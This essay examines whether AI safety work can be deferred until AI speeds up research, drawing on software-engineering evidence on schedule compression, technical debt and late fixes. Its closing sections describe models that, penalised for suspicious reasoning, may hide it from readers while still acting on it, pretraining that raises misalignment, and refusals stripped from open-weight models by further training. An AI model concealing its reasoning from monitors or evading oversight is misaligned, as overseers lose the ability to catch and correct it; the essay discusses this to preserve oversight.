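In 1999, astronomers at the University of Arizona worked out when it pays to postpone a calculation until computers are faster. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. Take a job that would need N months on today's machine. Someone who waits s months (s is now a delay, no longer a share) and then buys a new machine will finish after

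s + N × 2^(−s/18)

months. This total is smallest when s equals 26 × ln(N/26), where 26 months is 18 divided by the natural logarithm of 2. For a job shorter than 26 months the formula gives a negative delay, so the owner should start at once. A longer job finishes sooner if its owner waits until it has become a 26-month job. Their example would take 41.2 months today. After a year at the beach, the astronomers could buy a new computer, finish in another 26 months and still save more than three months overall.

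The same reasoning seems to favour deferring safety work, because AI is improving much faster than computers were in 1999. Suppose AI doubles the speed of alignment research every six months. That would happen if λ were 0.75 and effective labour doubled every 4.5 months. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software advances have been doubling the efficiency of AI training roughly that often. The threshold then falls from 26 months to under 9, and the best plan for the ten-year programme is to do nothing for 23 months and then finish in under 9, for a total of about 31.

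But the astronomers had a fixed budget and bought one computer. A research group can change its AI whenever a better one comes out. If it starts today and always uses the latest system, the work it completes by month t, measured in months at today's speed, is

8.66 × (2^(t/6) − 1)

This reaches 120, the whole programme, after about 23 months, when the group that waited for the ideal moment would only just be starting. So if changing tools is easy, waiting never makes the work finish sooner.

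Postponing the work can still be reasonable. A group that takes the first year off and then keeps up with the latest AI finishes after 25 months, less than two months behind the group that never stopped. The first year of work saves little time here, and the researchers might have spent that year on something more useful.

A fixed deadline changes this. If transformative AI arrives in 24 months, the group that started at once has finished a few weeks early, the group that took a year off has not finished, and the group that followed the astronomers' rule has done about a seventh of the work. Serial work also limits how long a group can wait. If one part of the programme takes a year with any tools, it has to start by month 12, and each month of delay after that makes it finish a month later. The forecast of better tools can also be wrong. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the waiting calculation,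 warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. A group that waits for a system that never arrives will have done no work in the meantime.

### Adding to AI labour or multiplying it

All these calculations treat human and AI research as the same kind of thing. A forum post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, contrasts two ways of combining them. In the additive model, alignment needs a certain total amount of research, and it doesn't matter how much of it is done by people and how much by AI. In the multiplicative model, people direct and judge research done by AI, so output is AI labour multiplied by human understanding.

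Suppose AI can do 1,000 person-years of research in each year of the crunch period, and ten people work on alignment for two years beforehand. In the additive model, they contribute 20 person-years and save the AI about a week. In the multiplicative model, if their work makes people 20% better at directing the AI, a twelve-month programme takes ten months. Kwa's formula for coding lies between the two, since it multiplies the inputs but dampens each with an exponent. With an exponent of 0.5 on human understanding, the same 20% improvement would save about one month.

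One reader of the post thought that early researchers should instead work on scalable oversight, a group of methods for supervising AI on work that people cannot easily check. The reader doubted that expert direction would be the bottleneck for long, and thought that companies would be held back more by not daring to use their most powerful models. In the reader's view, better oversight would let companies use those models without increasing the risk of catastrophe, and every research project would benefit. The reply was that nobody can estimate that risk well enough to know whether it has increased, and that learning to do so would take the kind of basic research the reader wanted to put second.

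Another reader found AI useful only on subjects they almost understood already, because it usually gave a series of convincing wrong answers before the right one. This fits the multiplicative model, and suggests that the multiplier might even be negative for people who cannot tell the wrong answers from the right one.

The right model probably depends on the task. When an experiment has a reliable score, AI can try thousands of variations and keep the best, so an hour of earlier human work adds little. Choosing what to score is closer to the multiplicative case, because a bad choice wastes all the labour that follows. That reason for early human work would disappear if AI learned to make such choices better than people and people could tell that it had.

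A reader also listed problems that a few years of early work could turn from ones AI can hardly speed up into ones it can. This work fits neither model neatly, but in terms of Amdahl's law, it reduces s. In the first example, cutting s from 10% to 5% saved six months, more than any improvement in the AI could have saved.

### What nobody has measured

No one has measured the serial share of alignment research. If AI did everything else 50 times faster, ten years of research would take about six months with a serial share of 3%, and more than three years with a share of 30%. Only the first would fit within Cotra's twelve months. Even for AI research in general, Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much long training runs and other slow processes will hold back progress.

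The total amount of work is also unknown. If alignment needs 10,000 person-years instead of 1,000, every duration in these examples becomes ten times longer unless labour increases to match. Researchers cannot estimate the total by listing the steps, because nobody can yet describe the solution.

It should be easier to learn something about λ. Trammell writes that the limits on parallel research have "barely been studied". He proposes giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see at what size the extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers to find out how much progress depends on computing power. A company could run both experiments on an alignment task with a clear score. Neither experiment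 would reveal much about conceptual research, where the serial share is probably largest.

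## Software projects under schedule pressure

Since the 1960s, software firms have tried to shorten projects by adding staff or hours, and some kept records of the results. AI companies propose roughly the same approach for safety work, with agents in place of staff. The software projects had an advantage over alignment research because someone could usually describe the finished product before work began. If they were still hard to compress, deferred safety work probably will be too, unless the difficulty comes from something specific to human teams.

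Much of this research concerns schedule pressure, the gap between the time a project has and the time it would normally take. A project that would normally take 20 months but has only 15 is under 25% pressure.

### Adding people to a late project

Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, made the best-known claim in the field in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975): "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". His example is a job that should take three people four months, with a milestone each month, but the team takes two months to reach the first milestone. If the manager underestimated only that first part, nine person-months of work remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people.

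One of the original three spends the third month training the newcomers, which uses up three person-months without advancing the project. The other two complete two person-months of work. That leaves five trained people with one month to do seven person-months of work. They also have to divide the job again into five parts, which wastes some half-finished work and lengthens testing. Brooks concluded that the project would be as late as if nobody had joined.

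His conclusion depends heavily on that last step. The original three would have finished at the end of month five. If the larger team lost time only to training, it would finish after about 4.4 months, so Brooks is right only if redividing and testing the work takes at least another three person-months. He was more confident about larger additions. Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law* quotes a passage in which the manager decides that the whole schedule was too optimistic and adds six people. Brooks expected a worse product, delivered later than the original three would have delivered it on a revised schedule.

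Training ends after a while, but team members have to keep communicating for as long as the project lasts. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people have 45 possible lines of communication and 50 people have 1,225. If communication within each pair takes 1% of both members' time, 50 people do the work of about 25, and adding a fifty-first doesn't increase output. Managers can avoid this by dividing a project so that most pairs never need to talk, but only if its parts are fairly independent.

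In the late 1980s, Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick tested Brooks's law with a computer simulation of a software project. Abdel-Hamid's *Investigating the Cost/Schedule Tradeoff in Software Development* (1990) is based on the same simulation. Adding people to a late simulated project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later. Delays arose mainly when managers kept hiring into the final stages. These results depend on the model, which Abdel-Hamid built from interviews and had software managers review. According to *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019), schedule pressure increases errors in the model but does not directly affect the speed of development.

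Brooks himself called his law an "outrageous oversimplification" (Wikipedia, *Brooks's law*). The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer thinks it describes bad management. In *A theorem of software engineering* (2019), he argues that a competent manager can shorten a project by adding people, but never by more than 25%. At that limit, a ten-year programme would still take seven and a half years. Meyer takes the figure from the software engineer Steve McConnell's survey of published studies and cost models, and regards it as close to a universal constant of the field.

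### Two formulas for the cost of a shorter schedule

COCOMO II, one of the most widely used models for estimating software effort, was calibrated on 161 projects by Barry Boehm's group at the University of Southern California. The *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (USC Center for Software Engineering, 2000) estimates that an average program of 100,000 lines takes 587 person-months, or a team of about 20 working for about 30 months. Cutting the schedule to 85% of normal multiplies the effort by 1.14, and cutting it to 75% multiplies it by 1.43. Finishing in 22 months would therefore take 839 person-months and a team of about 38. The extra effort goes into settling the design and removing risks early, and into doing more testing and documentation in parallel later.

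The manual's scale stops at 75%, which is weak evidence that deeper cuts are impossible, though many people treat them that way. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort*, suggested extending the scale to cover deeper cuts. They also compared each project's actual duration with the normal duration the model predicted. Of the 99 projects whose managers had reported a normal schedule, 19 had finished in less than 77% of the predicted time. Some of those teams may have been unusually fast, or the prediction may have been wrong.

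Yang and colleagues found problems with the multipliers too. Managers' reported schedule ratings matched those calculated from the data in only 26 of the 161 projects, and only about a dozen projects had reported the tightest schedules. For those projects, the multiplier needed to make the model's estimates correct had a median of 1.94, rather than the model's 1.43. In a larger database, the median was 1.62.

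Lawrence Putnam, whose company QSM sells estimation software, proposed a much steeper trade-off in the late 1970s. Putnam, in *Software Costing and Life Cycle Control*, relates the size of a program S to the total effort K and the development time t:

S = C × K^(1/3) × t^(4/3)

C measures how productive the tools and working conditions are. For a program of fixed size, rearranging the formula gives

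K = S³ / (C³ × t⁴)

Effort therefore rises with the inverse fourth power of time. In Putnam's worked example, shortening a project from 24 months to 21.9 raises the effort from 278 to 399 person-months. That is 43% more effort for a schedule cut of about 9%, whereas COCOMO II gives the same increase for a 25% cut. In Putnam's model, a 25% cut would multiply effort by 3.2. In this example, however, 21.9 months was already the shortest schedule within his program's limits, which included a maximum of 28 staff.

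| Estimate | Effort after a 15% cut | Effort after a 25% cut | Average staff after a 25% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCOMO II | 1.14 times | 1.43 times | 1.9 times |
| Yang and colleagues, larger database | 1.17 times | 1.62 times | 2.2 times |
| Yang and colleagues, original database | 1.20 times | 1.94 times | 2.6 times |
| Putnam | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 4.2 times |

Putnam's figures are much less trustworthy than the others. Shape of Code's *Putnam's software equation debunked* (2024) traces the equation to a line fitted to nine projects. Putnam reported that it also fitted a military collection of more than 400 systems, but he had to let C take a dozen or more different values to cover them all, which makes a good fit less impressive. Suelmann (2014), in *Putnam's Effort-Duration Trade-Off Law*, concluded that the law has "no credibility" after applying Putnam's method to unrelated random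 numbers and still obtaining a trade-off between effort and time.

Independent data do not show Putnam's pattern either. In *Time-Sensitive Cost Models in the Commercial MIS Environment*, Jeffery (1987) studied 47 business software projects and found that shorter or longer schedules had no consistent effect on effort. This is also a problem for COCOMO II, though a study of 47 projects could easily miss a 14% increase in effort.

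These multipliers imply values of λ, the exponent for parallel labour in the growth economists' equation. If a team has to be 1.9 times as large to finish in 75% of the time, λ is about 0.45. Yang and colleagues' figures imply 0.3 to 0.37, and Putnam's formula implies 0.2. Jeffery's result, taken at face value, implies about 1, because total effort does not change on average. The evidence from software is therefore consistent with almost any value from 0.2 to 1, but the better-supported formula implies a value well below the 0.75 used in some models of AI research.

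The value of λ makes a large difference for a compression as extreme as the AI companies have in mind. Doing ten years of research in one year takes nearly 170 times as many researchers if λ is 0.45, and 22 times as many if it is 0.75. The larger figure is an extrapolation, because COCOMO II was not calibrated for a 90% cut in schedule, and the true requirement could be far higher if some steps cannot be shortened at all.

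QSM has also compared large and small teams in its database of completed projects. For an information system of 100,000 lines of code, a team of 32 used 178 person-months on average, while a team of 4 used 24.5. The large team finished only about a week sooner but produced more than five times as many defects. According to QSM, the large team saved so little time because people had to find and fix those defects.

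That comparison probably makes large teams look worse than they are, because managers are likely to put more people on harder projects, which would take longer and have more defects with a team of any size. Even Putnam's own formula implies that seven times the effort should shorten a project by almost 40%. QSM's *Familiar Metric Management* calls a schedule "impossible" if nobody in a database of 4,000 projects has reported achieving it. This is useful advice for someone managing an ordinary software team, but it cannot rule out that a very different workforce might meet such a schedule.

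### What pressure does to the work

Kuutila and colleagues reviewed 102 papers and found that most cost and simulation models assume that a compressed schedule increases total effort. But of the studies that measured how projects turned out when managers or clients demanded a shorter schedule, seven found that time pressure made people more efficient, two found that it helped only up to a point, and two found that it made them less efficient.

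Nine studies found lower quality under schedule pressure and three found higher quality, though in two of those three the difference was negligible. So part of the apparent gain in efficiency may come from work that people skipped or did badly. Some of the resulting work comes only later, as maintenance, and studies that only cover the period before the customer accepts the product leave it out.

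The most careful study of company projects is *Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time and Effort* (Nan and Harter, 2009), which covers 66 projects at a large technology firm. It defines pressure as the share of the estimated budget or time that clients negotiated away. After adjusting for size, complexity, quality and working methods, Nan and Harter found that budget pressure had a U-shaped effect. According to a summary by the Norwegian research institute Simula, *Hva skjer når budsjett eller leveransedato presses?*, budget cuts of up to about 10% reduced effort and duration, cuts of 10% to 25% brought no further gain, and deeper cuts made performance worse.

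Nan and Harter found no such curve for schedule pressure. Simula takes this to mean that tighter deadlines had no measurable effect, whereas Kuutila and colleagues read the same regressions as showing that projects with tighter deadlines were somewhat shorter. Neither reading supports the idea that a severe deadline reliably ruins a project. Simula also counts the study as evidence against Brooks's law, because managers who brought in more resources seem to have offset the harm from tight deadlines. That evidence is indirect, since the study compared projects under different degrees of pressure, not projects that did and did not hire late.

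Such results can be unstable. In an earlier study that shared two of the same researchers, *The Impact of Schedule Pressure on Software Development*, Nan, Harter and Thomas (2003) found a U-shape for schedules. They calculated that projects finished soonest when managers cut the team's own estimate by 55%, and they found no significant loss of quality. They acknowledged that their sample was small but did not give its size, and the larger study did not reproduce the curve.

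All the studies of real projects have trouble separating the effects of schedule pressure from its causes. A project that is going badly for some other reason, such as a poor design, will run late, and its managers will then put it under pressure, so pressure and bad results will appear together even if the pressure does no harm. Clients may also demand the tightest schedules from the teams they trust most, which could make pressure look less harmful than it is. In one study of 530 projects in Kuutila and colleagues' review, schedule pressure was associated with higher costs and less satisfied clients. The study adjusted for project size, but that cannot show whether the pressure or the problems came first.

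Experiments avoid this problem, but they usually study students doing short tasks. In one, 130 students tested software by hand, some of them under a time limit. The hurried testers each found fewer defects but more per hour. The researchers estimated that several hurried testers working independently would find 71% more defects for the same total effort, though removing duplicate reports would take extra work. In another experiment, 60 people wrote database queries. Having less time did not make them faster, and they got fewer queries right, apparently because they knew no quicker method. This looks like a small-scale example of the difference between parallel and serial work, since testers can cover different parts of a program but a query has to be thought through.

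Data from a telecommunications company show a similar pattern. Staff named time pressure as the root cause of 40% of all defects. The share was 70% for algorithm defects, meaning wrong or inefficient logic, and 17% for missing or wrong functions. These are people's own explanations of their mistakes, so the exact percentages mean little.

Hurried developers often drop reviews, tests and documentation first. In a survey of 226 people, three-quarters named time pressure as an obstacle to software review. A 19-month study inside one company found that speed also damaged decisions. Quick decisions had helped the company grow, but its board came to value speed so highly that it ignored valid objections. In safety work, skipping checks is a more serious problem than lost productivity, because a company may not learn that its results are wrong.

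### Longer hours

Working longer hours adds labour without adding people, so it avoids training and extra communication, but fatigue limits how much it helps. The best evidence comes from British munitions factories in the First World War. In *The Productivity of Working Hours* (2015), the economist John Pencavel analysed records of workers there, most of them women. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 hours a week, and more slowly after that. Workers produced little more in 70 hours than in 56.

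Troubled projects are less of a problem for this study because hours depended largely on the army's demand for shells, not on how well a particular group was doing. A bigger concern is that the threshold may not apply to programmers or researchers, since machining a fuse is repetitive and managers could count the output. Researchers may become less productive after fewer hours, and when tired they may make a mistake that takes weeks to find.

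Evidence from game studios, which are notorious for overtime before a release, is closer to software but weaker. The Game Outcomes Project, a 2014 survey led by the developer Paul Tozour, collected nearly 300 completed responses about how teams worked and how their games turned out. Games made with more overtime did worse on the whole. Overtime may be a symptom of failure rather than a cause, because failing projects both fall behind schedule and work overtime. Tozour's team looked for signs that overtime had at least rescued projects in trouble and found none. But the developers already knew whether their game had succeeded when they responded, which may have biased their answers, and a survey of this kind can't show how the same projects would have turned out with normal hours.

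### Which of these limits AI agents would share

The findings on overtime do not apply to AI agents, which do not get tired, but they would still apply to the people who direct and check the agents. Pencavel's results suggest that a company whose safety staff work 80-hour weeks through a twelve-month crunch will get far less than double their usual contribution.

Training should also matter much less, since new copies of an agent need hardly any. Without the month of training in Brooks's example, the five workers would finish after 3.8 months, plus any time spent redividing the work. They would meet the original deadline if the redividing took less than one person-month. Brooks's law may therefore be a poor guide to adding agents late in a project, at least when the job is easy to divide.

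Communication overhead would shrink but not disappear. If two agents have built parts on incompatible assumptions, one of them has to redo its work, however quickly they discover the conflict. The amount of rework depends on how closely the parts are connected. Putnam's equation has faults, but he gave a good description of the underlying mistake, which is attempting steps in parallel when each needs the results of the one before.

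The experiment with hurried testers may overstate how much AI labour would help. Several quick testers did well because different people noticed different defects, but a hundred copies of one model would share the same biases and might mostly report the same defects. A company could reduce the overlap by using different models or giving each copy a different method, but it would have to measure how much this helped.

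AI could also reduce the effort each piece of work takes, which the formulas treat differently from adding staff. In Putnam's equation, raising the productivity parameter C by a factor of 1.6 shortens a project by 30% with no extra effort, whereas the same cut through added labour would take four times the effort. COCOMO II predicts a smaller benefit from higher productivity. If AI reduced the 100,000-line project from 587 person-months to 59, the normal schedule would fall only from 30 months to 14. That is partly because the model assigns about four people to the smaller job instead of twenty, as a human manager probably would. The schedule also reflects a pattern that has held for decades. QSM's *impossible region revisited* reports that recent projects typically last 2.0 times the cube root of the effort, close to the multipliers of 2.15 and 2.5 found around 1980. A company with plentiful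 agents need not follow that pattern, but it has little data on what happens if it doesn't.

Software teams skip tests partly because they are short of time, and AI agents could run many more tests for little money. But teams also skip checks because someone has promised a date. Even if agents finished the safety tests overnight, executives who feared that a rival would release first could still refuse to wait a month for people to study the results.

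## Technical debt and the cost of fixing things late

A software team that skips work to meet a date usually has to do it later, when it may cost more. Programmers have argued about the cost of such delays for fifty years and have measured some of it. If deferred safety work also gets more expensive with time, cheap AI labour in the crunch period may not make up for the delay.

### Principal and interest

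Technical debt is future work that a team creates by choosing a quicker, worse design now. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor in a 1992 conference report, according to his list of *Papers, Talks and Position Statements*. The principal is the work of replacing the design, and the interest is the extra effort of coping with it until then. Besker, Martini and Bosch (2019), in *Software Developer Productivity Loss Due to Technical Debt*, quote Cunningham's definition: "Every minute spent on not-quite-right code counts as interest on that debt."

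Suppose a shortcut saves a team ten days but then adds two days of work a week. After five weeks, the extra work has used up the ten days saved, and the team still has to do the rewrite. In *Technical Debt*, the programmer Martin Fowler thinks that within weeks, rather than months, shortcuts stop speeding up delivery. If he is right, shortcuts taken at the start of a twelve-month crunch period would be slowing the company down long before the end.

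Cunningham favoured taking on some technical debt, because he thought releasing software early taught programmers things they could not have learned otherwise. His condition was that they then reorganise the program to reflect what they had learned. Amodei's case for studying capable models is similar, since he expects researchers to learn most from a working system.

Delaying work creates technical debt when people keep building on the thing that the work would have changed. For example, a company might give its agents broad access to its computers because narrower permissions would take longer to design. Engineers then write tools that assume broad access, and they will have to rewrite each tool when someone restricts that access. Not all delayed work creates debt, since a test for a finished model may take no more effort to write next year.

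Deadlines seem to be the main reason that teams take on technical debt. *The Type to Take Out a Loan?* (2023) describes a study that identified 57 causes, of which deadline pressure ranked highest, and a later survey across several countries in which deadlines also ranked first. So a company would probably take on the most technical debt during the crunch period, when it would have the least time to fix it.

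### Debt in machine-learning systems

Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google argued in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that systems which learn from data accumulate debt especially easily. Programmers can usually divide an ordinary program into parts and change one without disturbing the rest. A learned model mixes all its inputs, so a change to one can alter how much the model relies on all the others. They called this "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and also applied it to training settings and the choice of data.

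One of their examples is the correction cascade. A team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one, so it trains a small second model to correct the first model's output. This is quick, but the second model now depends on the first one's particular errors, and improving the first may make the combination worse. After several such layers, the team may be unable to improve any part without harming the whole system. Safety filters could create the same problem. A company that tunes a filter to one model's failures may find that the next model fails less often but that more of its failures get past the filter.

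Sculley and his co-authors also describe feedback loops, in which a model influences its own future training data. They warn that time pressure can lead teams to use a prototype as a production system, even though results at small scale rarely hold at full scale. They mention the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code was still in its system.

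The paper draws on engineering experience at Google and does not measure how large the effects of technical debt are. Its examples include systems that mark email as spam or decide whether to show an advertisement, which are much simpler than today's language models. Still, Sculley and colleagues point out that a team may have a lot of debt while it is still moving quickly, because the full effects appear only over time, and this applies directly to AI companies. Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code is therefore a poor guide to how much debt the company has taken on.

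### Does a late fix cost 100 times more?

The best-known estimate of the cost of delay comes from Barry Boehm. His *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (1983) plotted the cost of correcting an error against the project phase in which the team found it, using data from IBM, Bell Labs, the defence contractor TRW and the telephone company GTE. The cost rose steeply from the requirements phase, when a team writes down what the program should do, to the phase when customers are using it. It rose much less for smaller projects.

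Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than fixing it during requirements and design. They added "often" to an older version of the claim because the ratio for small, noncritical systems was closer to 5. They noted that a good architecture (the division of a program into parts and the connections between them) could greatly reduce the ratio even in large critical systems by confining most fixes to small modules.

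Many people repeated the number without these qualifications. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues traced nearly every citation they found to Boehm's 1981 textbook or related work. They identified nine sources with evidence from real projects, but often could not get the underlying data. Some of the popular evidence may not exist. One example, discussed in the newsletter Computer Things, is a much-copied chart credited to an "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". The writer Laurent Bossavit searched for the study behind it, found none, and concluded that the institute, if it existed, was an internal training programme. TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) reports Bossavit's complaint that Boehm also misrepresented the few studies he cited, one of which had found a 2:1 ratio in the opposite direction.

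Menzies and his co-authors then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged the phase in which each mistake arose, the phase in which they removed it, and how long that took. The median times, in minutes per mistake, were as follows.

| Origin of the mistake | Fixed at the first review | Fixed in integration testing | Fixed in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
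| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

None of the increases in the table was statistically significant. The only significant increase in the study was threefold, for planning mistakes that developers fixed in unit testing, when they test small pieces of code separately. The time needed for slow fixes didn't grow dramatically either. At the 90th percentile, a requirements mistake took 42 minutes to fix at the first review and 126 minutes in system testing.

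These results rule out a universal hundredfold penalty, but they come from favourable conditions. The median project lasted two months and had six people. All the teams used a method that emphasises planning and early reviews, and they removed 44% of their mistakes before coding. Two of the researchers worked for the organisation that developed the method. The data stop before delivery, whereas Boehm and Basili's claim was about problems that teams fix afterwards. Fix times also varied so much that the near-doubling for requirements mistakes in system testing was not statistically significant.

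In *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, Derek Jones found a clearer trend in 7,000 mistakes from one safety-critical project. The time to fix a mistake rose roughly with the square root of the number of phases between making it and finding it, so a mistake found after four phases would take about twice as long to fix as one found after one phase.

### Why both results can be right

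The usual explanation for Boehm's curve is that people build on early mistakes. Changing one sentence of the requirements can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation. A wrong number in a single calculation affects much less, and a programmer can correct it in minutes whenever someone notices. Local mistakes like this are far more common, so a study of typical fix times mostly measures them.

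Delay can greatly increase the total time spent on fixes without changing the median. Suppose a project has 1,000 mistakes, of which 990 take ten minutes each to fix at any time. The other ten are faults in the architecture that take one day each to fix early and 100 days each to fix late. The median and 90th-percentile fixes take ten minutes either way, but the total is about 31 working days if the team fixes everything early and more than 1,000 if it waits. Real projects may be less extreme, but Boehm and Basili estimated that about 80% of avoidable rework comes from 20% of defects. They named hasty requirements as one major source and designs that allow only for normal conditions as another.

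Menzies and colleagues accept that early architectural decisions may still be too expensive to change. They contrast the basic design of an aircraft carrier, which builders must settle at the start, with its lift controls and radar displays, which programmers can revise later if the connections are well defined. They also cite a million-line missile-defence system in which design changes took only about twice as much effort as changes made during coding and testing. Boehm attributed this to a process that had removed the main architectural risks early. So late repairs can take little effort even in a large system, but this may depend on work done early.

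AI labour can offset the extra work of fixing something late. If a fix takes three times as much work later, but AI has made each worker ten times as productive by then, waiting reduces the worker time needed by 70%. But if the fix takes 100 times as much work, waiting increases the worker time tenfold. The problem is worse when part of the fix is serial, such as retraining a model, because the company may run out of calendar time even if it has enough labour.

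### What debt costs software teams

Besker and colleagues asked 43 developers at six companies to report, twice a week for seven weeks, how much working time they had lost to technical debt. The average was 23% and the median 17%, with company averages ranging from 18% to 52%. The lost time went mostly on extra testing, followed by extra analysis of existing code and reorganising it. The developers estimated the losses themselves, and may have been quicker to blame technical debt because the researchers had taught them what it was. Results from a second group of 47 developers at a German company supported the first group's.

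If the average is right, developers would have about 30% more useful time without technical debt. That is small compared with the speed-ups AI companies expect from automation. But a company that left its debt alone could lose a growing share of its time. In about a quarter of the cases where developers ran into existing debt, they said it forced them to add more, for instance by writing a workaround for an earlier workaround.

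*Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022) reports much larger differences between good and bad code. Tornhill and Borg graded 30,737 files from 39 proprietary codebases with a score called Code Health. Files in the worst category had 15 times as many reported defects as healthy files (3.7 per file against 0.25). Issues in the worst files took 124% longer to resolve on average, and the longest took about nine times as long as the longest in healthy files.

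Tornhill works for CodeScene, which sells the tool that calculates the score. The score is proprietary, and the codebases came from CodeScene's customers, but the researchers did not disclose how they were chosen. The study also cannot show that bad code caused the delays. The difficulty of some parts of a program may cause both bad code and slow repairs, and the defect counts are per file, so larger or busier files would look worse. Only 350 files, about 1%, were in the worst category, so debt may be a serious problem in a few places without slowing the whole company much.

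The evidence closest to AI labour is about Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. The gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automated code checkers rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases lasted. Further statistical analysis suggested that the extra warnings and complexity were major reasons for the later slowdown.

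Comparing each project with its own past and with similar projects makes this stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after study. The comparison still cannot rule out that some teams adopted Cursor just as they started a burst of new work that would have ended anyway. Lines of code are also a crude measure of progress. The agents of December 2026 are far more capable than those of early 2025, so they may write cleaner code and can do much of the rewriting needed to remove technical debt.

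AI coding tools could rewrite the old code, but a company would have to assign them to do it. He et al. conclude that quality assurance became a major bottleneck for early adopters and has to grow along with the speed of coding. This matters particularly for safety research, because a tangled program for testing models may contain an error that makes a dangerous model look safe, and the error won't be repaired unless someone notices it.

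### What pretraining sets and later training can change

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the early stage in which it learns to predict an enormous body of text. If later training (post-training) could correct anything that went wrong in pretraining, developers could leave alignment failures until late, as they can with a local bug. But if post-training mostly covers up tendencies that the model keeps, alignment failures are more like flaws in a program's architecture, which are hard to fix late.

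In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI in a model's training data affects the model's own alignment. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, on varying amounts of text about AI systems behaving well or badly. Adding synthetic documents about misaligned AI made the models behave noticeably worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

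Late training can change some of what pretraining sets, but apparently not all of it. For decisions about timing, the difference that remains after post-training matters more than the fall from 45% to 9%, because companies post-train their models before release anyway. The experiment used models small by current standards, and a test score may not predict what an agent will do during days of unsupervised work. Anthropic's early results with AI agents that repair alignment failures after training suggest that developers may be able to fix a good deal late. Tice and colleagues recommend alignment pretraining as a complement to post-training, not a replacement.

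Work that affects the early stages of training can still be done late, because developers can apply it to the next model they pretrain. A company that discovers in 2027 which documents improve alignment can add them to its next pretraining run, and it will have lost one generation of models. It loses more if there is no next run. If it kept improving the same model in post-training to save time, the model would keep whatever tendencies the original pretraining had left. Even a new pretraining run might not remove those tendencies if the old model had written much of the training data, which would create the kind of feedback loop the Google engineers described.

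Safeguards for open-weight models have a stricter deadline. The developer has to build them in before release, because it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can train the model further, which can remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) presents filtering the pretraining data as a way to build in safeguards that resist tampering. A model trained to refuse questions about making a pathogen may still contain the answer, but if the subject was filtered out of its pretraining data, someone would first have to train the model on it.

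Filtering pretraining data works better for limiting what a model knows than for changing how it tends to behave. Leaving out texts on dangerous biology would not stop a model from deceiving its users. Someone could also give the model the missing texts or let it search for them, and researchers working on defences may need a model that knows the subject. A developer therefore has to decide what a model should know, and for which users, before it pays for the pretraining run.

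### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer or act. A person or another model can read this text and sometimes catch a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. Developers could lose this method of oversight through choices they make for other reasons.

Architecture is one such choice. A model that reasons in words can carry only a limited amount of information from one written step to the next. A design that passed along long lists of numbers instead might reason better, but nobody could read the steps directly. Rewards are another such choice, because penalising reasoning that looks suspicious may teach the model to leave the suspicious parts out of the text and still act on them. Rewarding brevity could do milder damage, because the model might drop words that a human reader needs.

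A company whose models' reasoning had become unreadable could try to make it readable again by training a new model on the old design. By then its products and research tools might depend on the new design, and it would have to accept a weaker model while its rivals kept their stronger ones. Byrnes's warning about discovering a bad design too late applies here. The company could also train a system to translate the unreadable reasoning into words, but it would need a way to check that the translations were accurate.

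The value of preserving a model's written reasoning depends on how reliable it is. The text does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, so even a company that preserves it has only partial evidence. Interpretability research might advance enough during the crunch period to make the text unnecessary, but a company that counts on this gives up a method it can use now for one that may not arrive. Keeping reasoning readable mostly requires rejecting certain designs and rewards, and extra AI labour later would not make it easier to reverse a decision to adopt them.

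### Which properties can wait

The software evidence suggests that how hard it is to change a safety property later depends partly on what people have already built on it. For AI models, it also depends on whether the change requires new training and whether the model has already left the developer's control.

| Safety property | What sets it | What a late change requires | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
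| Filters and monitors outside the model | Separate software | Engineering and testing, much of which AI can do | Mostly |
| Conduct that post-training can reach | Post-training | More post-training, then tests of whether the change lasts | Mostly |
| Limits on what agents can access | The company's internal systems | Rewriting tools that assume wider access | The details can, but not the basic design |
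| Knowledge and tendencies from pretraining | The choice of training data | A new pretraining run | Only until the last run that matters |
| Readable reasoning | Architecture and rewards | A new model, perhaps a weaker one | No |
| Safeguards in an open-weight model | The version that the developer releases | Nothing can change copies already downloaded | Not beyond release |

The row on pretraining has the most direct experimental support, though only in small models. The other rows depend more on reasoning and on the comparison with software. The properties in the first two rows can also become harder to change. For example, a company that adds a new filter for every failure it finds may build a correction cascade that it has to take apart before it can safely replace the underlying model.

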